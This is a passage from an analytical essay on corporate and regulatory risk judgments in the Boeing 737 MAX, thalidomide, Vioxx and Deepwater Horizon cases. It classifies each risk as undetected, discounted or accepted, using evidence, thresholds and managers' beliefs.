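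In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the flight-control software, and described the result as "catastrophic". According to Boeing's documents, the aircraft had picked up too much speed for the pilot to regain control. The company repeated this finding in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing replied that nobody had required it to, and the committee agreed but called the silence "inexcusable".

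One slow reaction shows that the safety case depended heavily on the four-second assumption, though not how often airline pilots would be slow. In 2012 the risk may still have been small. MCAS needed a high G-force as well as a high angle of attack, so a broken sensor alone would not have triggered it in ordinary flight. Boeing knew the malfunction could be deadly but had reason to think it would be very rare. If so, *e* was below *t* and the risk at this stage was undetected by the test's definition, even though engineers had seen the danger.

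The redesign of March 2016 raised *e* because a single false reading could now activate MCAS. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the change. Teal later told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, though none of them formally reported to him. Someone at Boeing knew each of these facts. In December 2015 an engineer had asked, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures", but Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the redesign. For Teal the risk counts as discounted, as it did for the shuttle officials who never heard about Thiokol's objection.

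In June 2016 the warnings became more specific. During a test flight, MCAS worked against a pilot who was trying to adjust the stabilizer. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor recommended looking into it. When an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS "shuts down immediately". Another asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. The reply was that it probably was not, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim" (with the stabilizer far from where it should be), which is broadly what happened in both crashes.

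Attendees at a meeting on 22 June considered a false high reading and saw "[n]o need to redesign". Boeing later explained that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage the problem with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". The risk was discounted. There is no sign that anyone at the meeting thought the aircraft was dangerous and proceeded anyway, and their argument for safety relied on the reaction time that results from the simulator session had cast doubt on.

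After the crashes, some people defended the assumption about pilots by blaming the crews and airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. However, the captain of flight 610 had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and his first officer more than 4,200. The Ethiopian captain had over 5,500 hours, although his first officer had only 207. Boeing sold the MAX worldwide, so the assumed reaction time had to be realistic for all the crews who would fly it, including inexperienced ones.

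### What the FAA was told

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer. Selected Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, judge on the agency's behalf whether a design meets the rules. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It initially retained approval of a safety analysis covering MCAS, but delegated that to Boeing in December 2016, three months before it certified the aircraft.

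Boeing employees decided how to present the software at a meeting in 2013. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The group agreed to keep the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older system that also adjusted the stabilizer. An authorised representative approved the plan.

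Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the House committee that it had repeatedly identified MCAS to the FAA by name and as "new", that it had reported the expansion to low speeds "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, partly supports this. In passages the committee quotes, the panel said the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but that the information was fragmented and went to disconnected groups. Boeing had also failed to update some certification documents after the redesign. The panel thought that FAA specialists who knew all the details would probably have demanded a separate review, which would probably have exposed the danger.

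The panel faulted the FAA as well as Boeing. It found that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the software, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the panel found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived such pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

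When the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, its own staff had apparently seen neither the ten-second result nor the emails about a faulty sensor. The risk therefore looks undetected by the FAA, though Boeing discounted it. However, at least four authorised representatives, who were supposed to act for the FAA, knew about the ten-second result. If their knowledge counts as the FAA's, the FAA's *e* was as high as Boeing's, and the FAA also discounted the risk. Delegation was meant to give the regulator access to the manufacturer's expertise, but these representatives did not pass on what they knew.

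### The manual and the missing alert

Boeing promised airlines that pilots who already flew the previous 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. Its contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, and Southwest had 200 firm orders. The FAA accepted a computer course instead, which it estimated would take about two hours.

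On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. Boeing argued that the system operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the original version much better than the new one. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner did either.

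Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft rather than to "educate them on the system details". But Boeing was relying on those pilots to diagnose an MCAS malfunction within seconds. Indonesia's accident investigators pointed out that a crew who did not know about MCAS might mistake it for speed trim, although MCAS moves the stabilizer faster. The committee found it difficult to know whether Boeing had set out to deceive or had judged badly. Even deliberate concealment would not settle how to classify the risk, because someone can hide a system to save training costs while believing it is safe. The documents clearly show that Boeing worried about the cost of training but show much less worry about a crash, so discounted risk is again the better description.

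The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, leaving more than 80 percent of the fleet without it. Boeing did not notice the error when it tested the software in July 2015. The company found it in August 2017, after the MAX had entered service, and decided to leave the repair until 2020. An authorised representative agreed to the delay.

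Boeing drafted a notice to airlines about the nonworking alert but never sent it, and did not tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the defect. A manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as though it worked. The FAA later said that safety regulations did not require the alert, though Boeing had to supply it because it was part of the approved design. Boeing could therefore regard the defect as minor, and on its own it was. It mattered more because MCAS depended on a single sensor, and a working alert could have warned a crew that one of the plane's two sensors was wrong.

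### Flying on after Lion Air

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew the aircraft that would crash the next day. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor, which gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warning messages in the maintenance log, but not the movement of the stabilizer or the use of the switches. The next crew countered more than 20 MCAS activations before they lost control.

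After the crash, Boeing and the FAA could no longer consider an MCAS malfunction hypothetical. On 6 November Boeing sent a bulletin about false sensor readings, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring the flight manual to include a procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Neither document named MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft of the directive. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

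In December the FAA estimated that if Boeing left MCAS as it was, the MAX would have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the whole fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA made the estimate using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology and included it in a presentation for an internal review board, dated 11 December and headed "Unsafe Condition Determination". The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

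The risk over the next few months was much lower than the lifetime total, because few of the aircraft had been built yet. Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet would fly for 30 years and average ten times its late-2018 size. Fifteen crashes would then average 0.5 a year over the fleet's lifetime, but only 0.05 a year at its late-2018 size, or about a 2.5 percent chance of a crash in six months. If the directive improved pilots' responses enough to remove nine-tenths of the risk, the chance would be about 0.25 percent. The case for flying on thus depended heavily on the directive. It also depended on the assumption, which had just failed, that pilots would use a procedure correctly under pressure.

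The FAA said at the time that it did not have the data to justify grounding the aircraft. It had some reason for caution, since only one aircraft had crashed and there were questions about Lion Air's maintenance. Boeing was more confident, writing in January 2019 that adding MCAS did "not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety" and proposing that pilots learn about the system only from printed material. The FAA warned on 1 March that this might not be enough. Nine days later the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, after a false reading had triggered MCAS four times. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

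The House committee says that Boeing and the FAA "gambled with the public's safety" between the crashes. The evidence still suggests that Boeing discounted the risk, since it kept arguing that pilots could cope. "Gambled" is a more accurate description of the FAA's conduct. Unlike the NASA managers who labelled foam an accepted risk, FAA staff had calculated a large number of deaths and treated the aircraft's condition as unsafe. Anyone who approved further flights based on that analysis accepted a risk, unless they believed that the directive had made it negligible for the time being.

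It is less clear whether the people in charge had read the analysis. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee a year later that he was not familiar with its details. He also said he could not recall any conversation with Boeing about the MAX between the crashes, although emails show that he and a Boeing vice-president had arranged a call about Lion Air in January 2019. If Bahrami made the decision without knowing the estimate, his *b* may have been low, and for him the risk was discounted. Even so, this is the closest that either the shuttle or the MAX comes to a calculated acceptance, because the calculation existed while the decision to keep flying was still in effect.

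### The prosecution

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA, and agreed to defer the prosecution in a settlement worth more than $2.5 billion. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had given misleading information about MCAS to the FAA group responsible for training requirements. Forkner was the only individual prosecutors took to trial, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

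In 2024 the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Texas rejected the plea deal that December. In 2025 the two sides reached a new agreement that spared Boeing a prosecution. Relatives of the victims objected, but in November 2025 the judge granted the department's request to dismiss the charge. To convict Boeing of this offence, prosecutors would have had to prove that it deceived the FAA, but not that anyone there expected the aircraft to crash. Even a full trial might therefore not have revealed the managers' *b*.

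## Drug safety records: thalidomide and Vioxx

Drug trials count patients and injuries, so a statistician can work out years later how strong the evidence against a medicine was on a given date. That makes *e* easier to estimate for drugs than for most products. Nobody could calculate from Boeing's emails and simulator notes, for example, how dangerous MCAS should have looked before the first crash. Even for drugs, though, a company's managers may not have disclosed their *b*.

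Thalidomide was a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. When it went on sale, there was no evidence that it could harm a fetus, but it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children before its makers withdrew it in 1961 and 1962. Vioxx was an arthritis painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks. Merck kept selling it for about four years while the evidence against it built up, and an estimated 80 million people had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it in 2004.

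### A sedative that seemed harmless

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal made thalidomide in 1954 and launched it in 1957. Its main attraction was safety. An overdose of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, could easily kill, but Grünenthal's laboratory animals survived very high doses of thalidomide. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* describes leaflets the company printed in 1956 that recommended the drug for pregnant women and for complaints ranging from poor concentration to tuberculosis. In Britain, the distributor Distillers used the drug's low toxicity to persuade doctors to prescribe it instead of barbiturates, especially in pregnancy.

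Lethal-dose tests on adult animals cannot show what thalidomide does to a fetus, but toxicity testing in the 1950s consisted largely of such tests and checks for organ damage. No law required companies to test new sedatives on pregnant animals. Some companies did so anyway, and Grünenthal could have but did not. Many doctors assumed that the placenta protected the fetus, although researchers already knew of exceptions such as aminopterin, a cancer drug that had caused malformations. According to *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy*, there was also no screening in humans before the authorities licensed the drug.

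If Grünenthal had tested thalidomide on pregnant animals, it would probably have used rats, whose young would probably have looked normal. The drug makes a protein called cereblon destroy other proteins that a developing limb needs, but rodent cereblon is slightly different. *Thalidomide-Revisited* notes that the only evidence of safety came from rodents, and credits the disaster with revealing how differently species can react to a medicine. Researchers later reproduced the deformities in rabbits and monkeys, but in 1957 nobody had a reason to prefer those species.

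At launch, both *e* and *b* were low for harm to the fetus, so the risk was undetected. But *e* was low only because Grünenthal had no evidence about thalidomide's effects in pregnancy when it recommended the drug to pregnant women.

### Numb feet and an American reviewer

Thalidomide also damaged the nerves of adults who took it for months. Doctors began reporting this to Grünenthal in about 1959, and the company played it down. At the end of 1960, the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a doctor in Scotland, about patients who had used the drug for long periods. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* summarises their symptoms as tingling or numbness in the feet and later the hands, cold and pale toes, slight unsteadiness and leg cramps at night. The symptoms subsided when the patients stopped taking the drug. Advertisements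 still called thalidomide completely safe until its withdrawal in November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. By then the evidence of nerve damage was well above any reasonable *t*, so Grünenthal had at least discounted that risk, and had accepted it if its managers privately believed the reports.

The American company Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960 for permission to sell the drug. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept asking for more. After reading Florence's letter, she asked Merrell about nerve damage. She then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, because something that could injure an adult's nerves might also injure a fetus. Merrell had no good answer, and the application was still pending when news of the birth defects arrived from Germany. Merrell had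 given samples to doctors in the United States for trials, so some babies there were harmed, but far fewer than if the drug had gone on general sale.

*Thalidomide-Revisited* attributes the FDA's refusal to approve the drug to nerve damage, a hazard that the agency heeded and Grünenthal did not. Kelsey had not discovered the danger to the fetus, but the refusal delayed the drug long enough for that much worse hazard to come to light. The three classes don't capture this benefit of acting on a warning, because each hazard is classified separately.

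### How doctors found the birth defects

Many of the affected babies had phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow close to the trunk because the long bones of the limbs are short or missing. The condition is so rare that a few cases in one city were enough to cause alarm. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, asked the mothers of malformed babies what they had taken while pregnant, and in mid-November 1961 he told Grünenthal that he suspected thalidomide. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, reached the same conclusion from his own patients. He wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20 percent of the babies whose mothers had taken the drug had severe abnormalities, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5 percent. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in late November.

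Whether the company had earlier warnings about birth defects is still disputed. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates the first known case of phocomelia after exposure to the drug to 1956, before the launch, and the Brazilian review mentions reports of malformed newborns in 1959. Lawyers and campaigners for the survivors have argued that Grünenthal received reports linking the drug to malformations well before Lenz contacted it. The company says it could not have known and that its testing met the standards of the time. German prosecutors put several of its staff on trial in 1968, but the trial ended without a verdict in 1970, after Grünenthal agreed to pay compensation.

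Some babies are born with malformations whatever their mothers take, so even a case from 1956 was a warning only if somebody connected it with the drug. A letter from a doctor asking whether thalidomide was responsible would have been a warning, and several such letters would have raised *e* considerably. If Grünenthal received them and kept selling the drug, it discounted or accepted the risk in the months after they arrived. The risk at the launch in 1957 would still count as undetected.

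### Vioxx and the two enzymes

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 helps make substances that protect the stomach lining, while COX-2 appears mainly in inflamed tissue. Blocking both relieves pain but can cause ulcers and bleeding. Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to block COX-2 and leave COX-1 alone.

The two enzymes also affect clotting. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clots. Blood vessel walls are thought to use COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which discourages clots. A drug that blocks only COX-2 might therefore reduce prostacyclin without reducing thromboxane, making clots more likely.

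Merck knew about this possibility before it began selling Vioxx. Its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, says that early studies had found less of a prostacyclin by-product in the urine of people taking the drug. Merck's 1998 application to the FDA included this finding and eight arthritis trials with about 5,400 patients. In those trials, the risk of a serious clotting event, such as a heart attack or stroke, was 0.92 times the risk on older painkillers. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 1.67, so the trials could not rule out an increase of two-thirds.

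The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. At that point the evidence for the clotting hazard was a plausible mechanism and a urine test, while the trials were reassuring but imprecise. The risk probably counts as undetected, even though scientists had described the hazard quite exactly. Merck had taken the theory seriously enough to set up panels of outside specialists in 1998 to check suspected clotting events in its later trials.

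### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

VIGOR was the first trial to use the panels. Merck designed it to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Half of them took part for nine months or more. Participants could not take aspirin, because it would have obscured the difference in stomach damage.

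The results, which arrived in March 2000, showed that Vioxx had roughly halved the rate of ulcers, bleeds and perforations, from 4.49 to 2.08 per 100 patient-years. But 45 patients on Vioxx had a confirmed clotting event, compared with 19 on naproxen, and heart attacks accounted for most of the difference.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* article that announced the trial that November counted 17 heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, later wrote that the data submitted to them had omitted three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation* (2005) then reported that there had been 20, compared with four among patients on naproxen. According to a Merck memo from July 2000, at least two of the article's authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication.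 Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date fixed in advance.

Merck had reported all 20 heart attacks to the FDA in August 2000, and the agency published them the following February. Leaving three out of the journal article therefore misled doctors who relied on it more than it misled the regulator. The omission made the danger look only slightly smaller, since including the three cases raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.0. The article's interpretation probably mattered more, because it presented the result as fewer heart attacks on naproxen and did not discuss whether Vioxx might cause them.

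VIGOR had no placebo group, so its result could mean that Vioxx was dangerous, that naproxen was protective, or both. Merck thought naproxen was protective, and had some good evidence. At the trial's dose, naproxen suppressed platelet clumping almost completely between tablets, as aspirin does but ibuprofen does not. In a trial of 464 patients who had just been treated for a heart attack, a related painkiller, flurbiprofen, had cut further heart attacks by 71 percent. Merck was also running placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx in elderly people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild memory problems. As of September 2000, patients on Vioxx in those trials had clotting events at 0.85 times the rate of patients on placebo.

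If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented four-fifths of heart attacks to produce a fivefold difference, which would make it much more powerful than aspirin. But there were so few heart attacks that the confidence interval ran from 1.7 to about 20. If the true relative risk was 1.7, naproxen had to prevent only about 40 percent of heart attacks. That is still a large effect, but Merck's explanation that naproxen protected the heart was not absurd in 2000.

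Later studies suggest that Merck was partly right. Researchers at the University of Berne pooled 11 studies of patients taking naproxen outside trials and found that it reduced heart attacks by about 14 percent. They thought this was too little to explain VIGOR's result, but it could explain part of it. If Vioxx multiplies the risk of clotting events by 1.9, roughly what a later placebo-controlled trial found, and naproxen by 0.86, comparing the two drugs should give a ratio of about 2.2. VIGOR's ratio for clotting events was 2.38. The calculation is rough because the doses and outcomes differed, but it suggests that the two drugs' effects could have combined.

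### From VIGOR to the withdrawal

Merck considered a trial in patients with acute heart disease but rejected the idea, and it started no other trial designed mainly to measure heart attacks. In October 2002 it finalised a plan to combine the heart data from three placebo-controlled trials that had other purposes, with more than 25,000 patients in total. The last of these did not begin until 2003. Meanwhile Merck kept updating a pooled analysis of its trials, which eventually covered more than 32,000 patients, and gave the results to regulators. In 2002 the FDA approved a new label that advised caution in patients with narrowed heart arteries. This partly addressed the warning, since it could steer some vulnerable patients away from the drug.

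Further signs appeared in the Alzheimer's trials, which ended in 2003. Clotting events were about equally common on Vioxx and placebo overall, but less common on Vioxx in the first 18 months and more common afterwards. Merck looked for the same pattern in its pooled data, did not find it, and concluded that the pattern was due to chance. More worryingly, 36 patients had died while taking Vioxx and 19 while taking placebo. Merck saw no particular cause of death that pointed to the drug, although clotting had killed 11 patients on Vioxx and 5 on placebo.

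The trial that ended Vioxx's sales, APPROVe, tested whether the drug could prevent new bowel polyps, which can turn into cancer. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, report that the trial assigned 1,287 people to 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day and 1,299 to placebo, for three years. Confirmed clotting events occurred in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.11. Ten people died in each group. The trial's outside safety board recommended stopping it about two months early, and on 30 September 2004 Merck ended the trial and withdrew Vioxx worldwide.

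Merck said that the risk had appeared only after 18 months of treatment. This helped its defence because most earlier trials were shorter and could not have revealed a delayed effect. But the 18-month comparison was chosen after the results were known, and later evidence weakened it. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), which followed the same patients for at least a year after they stopped treatment, found that the relative risk did not change much over time and concluded that the data were compatible with an early increase in risk.

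Estimates of the total harm from Vioxx vary widely. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a polemic against drug-company influence on research, cites an estimate of up to 120,000 heart attacks and similar events in the United States, with 40,000 to 60,000 deaths. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that there could have been 1.3 million extra events worldwide. This figure seems to come from multiplying 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in the APPROVe trial by 80 million users. It is probably much too high, because the trial lasted three years and many users must have taken the drug for far less time.

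### When the evidence was strong enough

A cumulative meta-analysis can date the moment at which a hazard became detectable. A meta-analysis combines several trials into one estimate, and a cumulative one repeats the calculation each time a new trial becomes available. If *x* is the logarithm of the relative risk in a trial and *w* is that trial's weight, which is larger when the trial is more precise, the estimate after *k* trials is

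*X*ₖ = (*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

The 95 percent confidence interval around *X*ₖ is *X*ₖ ± 1.96 / √(*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ). A relative risk of 1 has a logarithm of 0, so the evidence conventionally counts as significant once the interval excludes 0, which is equivalent to a *p*-value below 0.05.

The Berne researchers published such an analysis five weeks after the withdrawal. They combined 18 trials in patients with arthritis or back pain, counted only heart attacks, and included each trial in the year its data first reached the FDA, a major conference or a journal.

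| Data included | Patients | Heart attacks | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | 0.855 |
| VIGOR added | 13,269 | 40 | 0.070 |
| Next trial added | 14,247 | 44 | 0.034 |
| End of 2000 | 20,742 | 52 | 0.010 |
| End of 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 0.007 |

On this count, the evidence became significant during 2000, and the relative risk was 2.30 by the end of the year. The researchers concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

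Nearly all the change came from VIGOR, however, so the result depends on how one interprets the comparison with naproxen. The relative risk was 1.04 (interval 0.34 to 3.12) in the trials that compared Vioxx with placebo and 2.93 in those that compared it with naproxen. The researchers tested whether the choice of comparison drug mattered and found that chance could explain the gap. But with only 64 heart attacks, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Merck could reasonably say that this analysis had not disproved its explanation.

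Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided the problem in 2009 by using only placebo-controlled trials, 30 in all, with 20,152 participants. Their data included unpublished results that MDedge says became available only through lawsuits against Merck. They counted deaths from any cause as well as clotting events. The relative risk was 2.18 by December 2000, which was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). It was 1.35 by June 2001 (*p* = 0.05) and 1.39 by April 2002 (*p* = 0.02).

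The Berne analysis reached significance earlier mainly because it included VIGOR, whose large difference may have been partly due to naproxen. Ross and colleagues used placebo trials, where the difference was smaller and enough events took longer to accumulate. They also counted different outcomes, in a wider range of patients. The two dates also mean slightly different things, because the Berne researchers used data that had reached regulators or other scientists by then, while Ross and colleagues could also use results that only Merck had.

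A Merck spokesman told MDedge that the later analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". All of its authors were or had been consultants to people suing the company. Merck's chief executive had told a Senate committee in 2004 that, before APPROVe, the combined trials showed no difference from placebo in confirmed heart events, according to Medical Xpress (2009). Both statements about the data could be true, because Merck's figure covered events that its panels had confirmed, while Ross and colleagues counted events as the trial doctors had reported them and added all deaths, including the extra deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. Counting every death avoids arguments about cause but includes deaths unrelated to the drug.

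A third approach would not have needed trials. Moslemzadeh and colleagues searched British family doctors' records for Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or episode of heart failure. When they compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods, a significant association appeared in data up to May 2001, two years after the British launch. When they compared these patients with similar Vioxx users who had not had such an event, the association took three years to appear.

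The two-year result is less certain. Use of a new drug tends to grow, so patients are more likely to be taking it in a recent period than an earlier one even if it is harmless. The researchers also knew which side effect to look for. But their study helps explain why individual doctors didn't notice the problem with Vioxx, whereas Lenz and McBride had noticed the one with thalidomide. Heart attacks are common in elderly people with arthritis, and no doctor could tell which ones Vioxx had caused. Even a very large number of extra heart attacks could go unnoticed until someone counted the cases and checked them against a comparison group.

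None of these dates is exactly when *e* passed *t*. Checking for significance after every trial also produces more false alarms than checking once. But a risk can be serious before a company is 95 percent confident that its drug causes heart attacks. Suppose a careful analyst at the end of 2000 had given Merck's explanation a 70 percent chance of being right. That would leave a 30 percent chance that a drug with millions of users was causing heart attacks, when other painkillers were available. If the relative risk was as high as the Berne researchers estimated, Vioxx would cause one extra heart attack for every 70 patients like those in Tennessee's Medicaid programme who took it for a year. The analyst could therefore think Merck was probably right and still put *e* above *t* from about the end of 2000.

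### What Merck believed

Much of Merck's conduct suggests a low *b*. It reported the VIGOR data to the FDA, kept analysing its trials, and tested Vioxx against placebo in thousands of people. In its briefing, Merck said that the "weight of the evidence" in 2000 favoured a protective effect of naproxen. The Alzheimer's trials were large enough to detect an increase as big as the one in VIGOR, and they had not shown one. On this view, Merck mistakenly treated the absence of a very large effect as evidence that there was no effect, and so discounted the risk, as did the NASA managers who thought that erosion had a known limit.

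Other evidence fits this less well. In 2004 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Merck emails, including one from 2000 in which a senior researcher wrote that the heart risk was "clearly there". Merck also gave its sales representatives a document called "Dodge Ball Vioxx" on how to handle questions about the drug. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes another trial, ADVANTAGE, whose published article left out some of the deaths among participants. Merck staff wrote the first draft, and the lead author said he had relied on the heart data the company gave him.

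The sales document shows that Merck wanted to protect Vioxx, but not that the people who wrote it thought the drug was dangerous. Boeing's reluctance to draw attention to MCAS is similarly limited as evidence. The email is better evidence of what its writer believed. If he still held that view after the company had settled on the naproxen explanation, and had the authority to stop sales, he accepted the risk. Merck's other managers may have found the explanation convincing, particularly since Vioxx earned the company $2.5 billion in 2003.

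## Court records: Deepwater Horizon, Fukushima, the Ford Pinto and asbestos

Lawsuits have produced some of the best evidence of what managers believed. A court can order a company to hand over its letters and test results, and opposing lawyers can question its managers under oath. Some of the unpublished Vioxx data came out this way.

But a court decides only what the law requires it to decide. Negligence does not require awareness of the danger, so a judge can find a company negligent without deciding what its *b* was. Recklessness usually does, as in the *Model Penal Code*, but a criminal charge must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, so an acquittal may mean only that the evidence about *b* was ambiguous. Many cases also settle before anyone rules on the facts, and judges who know that a disaster happened may overrate how foreseeable it was.

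### The cement at Macondo

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the gas exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP had designed the well and directed the work. Transocean owned the rig and employed its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement.

Drillers hold back the oil and gas in deep rock by filling the well with a heavy fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, oil and gas enter the well, but if it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that the rock at Macondo cracked on 9 April. BP's engineers calculated that drilling much deeper might crack it again, so they stopped at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200.

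The crew then had to seal the bottom of the well. They lowered a long steel tube called the casing, and Halliburton pumped cement down the inside. The cement was supposed to flow out at the bottom and rise into the gap between the casing and the rock, where it would harden and keep the oil and gas out. Nobody could see whether it had, because the cement was miles below the rig.

BP's engineers worried most that the pressure of pumping would crack the rock and the cement would drain away. To keep the pressure down, they circulated about 350 barrels of mud beforehand, although cleaning the well fully would have taken 2,760. They pumped the cement slowly and used only about 60 barrels of it, enough to reach 500 feet above the highest layer of oil and gas. BP's guidelines called for 1,000 feet. They also chose a cement lightened with nitrogen bubbles. Each of these choices reduced the chance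 of cracking the rock but made the cement less likely to seal the well.

Halliburton had evidence that the foamed cement was unstable, meaning its bubbles might merge and leave it porous. The cement failed two laboratory tests in February. Halliburton sent BP one of the results without pointing out the problem, and there is no evidence that anyone at BP looked at it. The cement failed a third test in April, though Halliburton later claimed that its staff had performed that test badly. The laboratory then conditioned the cement for twice as long and got an arguably better result, but Halliburton may not have had that result when it pumped the cement.

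A Halliburton engineer had also run a computer model of the job. It predicted that mud would leave channels in the cement unless BP used more than six centralizers, which hold the casing in the middle of the hole. A BP manager had 15 more flown to the rig. John Guide, who led BP's well team, objected that they were the wrong type and might come off during installation, and that fitting them would take ten hours. The crew used six. Brett Cocales, a BP engineer, wrote in an email, "But, who cares, it's done, end of story," and added that they would "probably be fine".

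Cocales went on to write that he would rather repair a bad cement job than have the casing get stuck on its way down. He had accepted some chance of faulty cement, which the crew could fix if they found it. He had not necessarily accepted a serious chance of a blowout, although his words can sound that way out of context. Someone can have a high *b* for a costly repair and a low *b* for eleven deaths.

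### The misread test

The crew finished pumping cement soon after midnight on 20 April. They had not lost any mud, so BP sent home the technicians waiting to examine the cement with acoustic instruments. That left only one test that could show whether the bottom of the well was sealed.

Before the rig was due to leave, the crew would replace much of the heavy mud with seawater. This would reduce the pressure holding back the oil and gas by about 2,350 pounds per square inch (psi). A negative-pressure test imitates the reduction while the well is still under control. The crew releases the pressure in a pipe leading into the well, closes the pipe and watches the gauge. The pressure stays at zero if the cement is sound, and a rise means that something is leaking in.

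When the crew first tried this, at about 5 p.m., they could not get the pressure below 266 psi, and it jumped to 1,262 psi when they closed the pipe. They tightened a leaking seal near the seabed and tried twice more. Both times the pressure fell to zero but rose again, to at least 773 psi the first time and 1,400 psi the second. According to BP's men on the rig, a Transocean supervisor named Jason Anderson said this was a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the seal pressed down on it and raised the pressure underneath.

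Don Vidrine, one of BP's two senior representatives on board, insisted on repeating the test on a second pipe, the kill line. Pressure in the kill line stayed at zero for 30 minutes, while the first pipe still showed 1,400 psi. Both pipes led to the same place, so the readings should have matched. A thick fluid may have blocked the kill line. BP had mixed it from leftover materials, partly to avoid disposing of them on land. At 8 p.m. the men declared the test a success. The crew began replacing the mud, and the first explosion came at 9:49.

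The National Commission thought the pressure readings "were not ambiguous" and repeatedly showed that oil or gas was entering the well. It believed the men had assumed from the start that the well could not be flowing and had kept testing until they convinced themselves they were right. But neither the regulations nor BP gave them a standard procedure for reading the test, nobody had formally trained them in it, and they apparently knew little about the problems with the cement.

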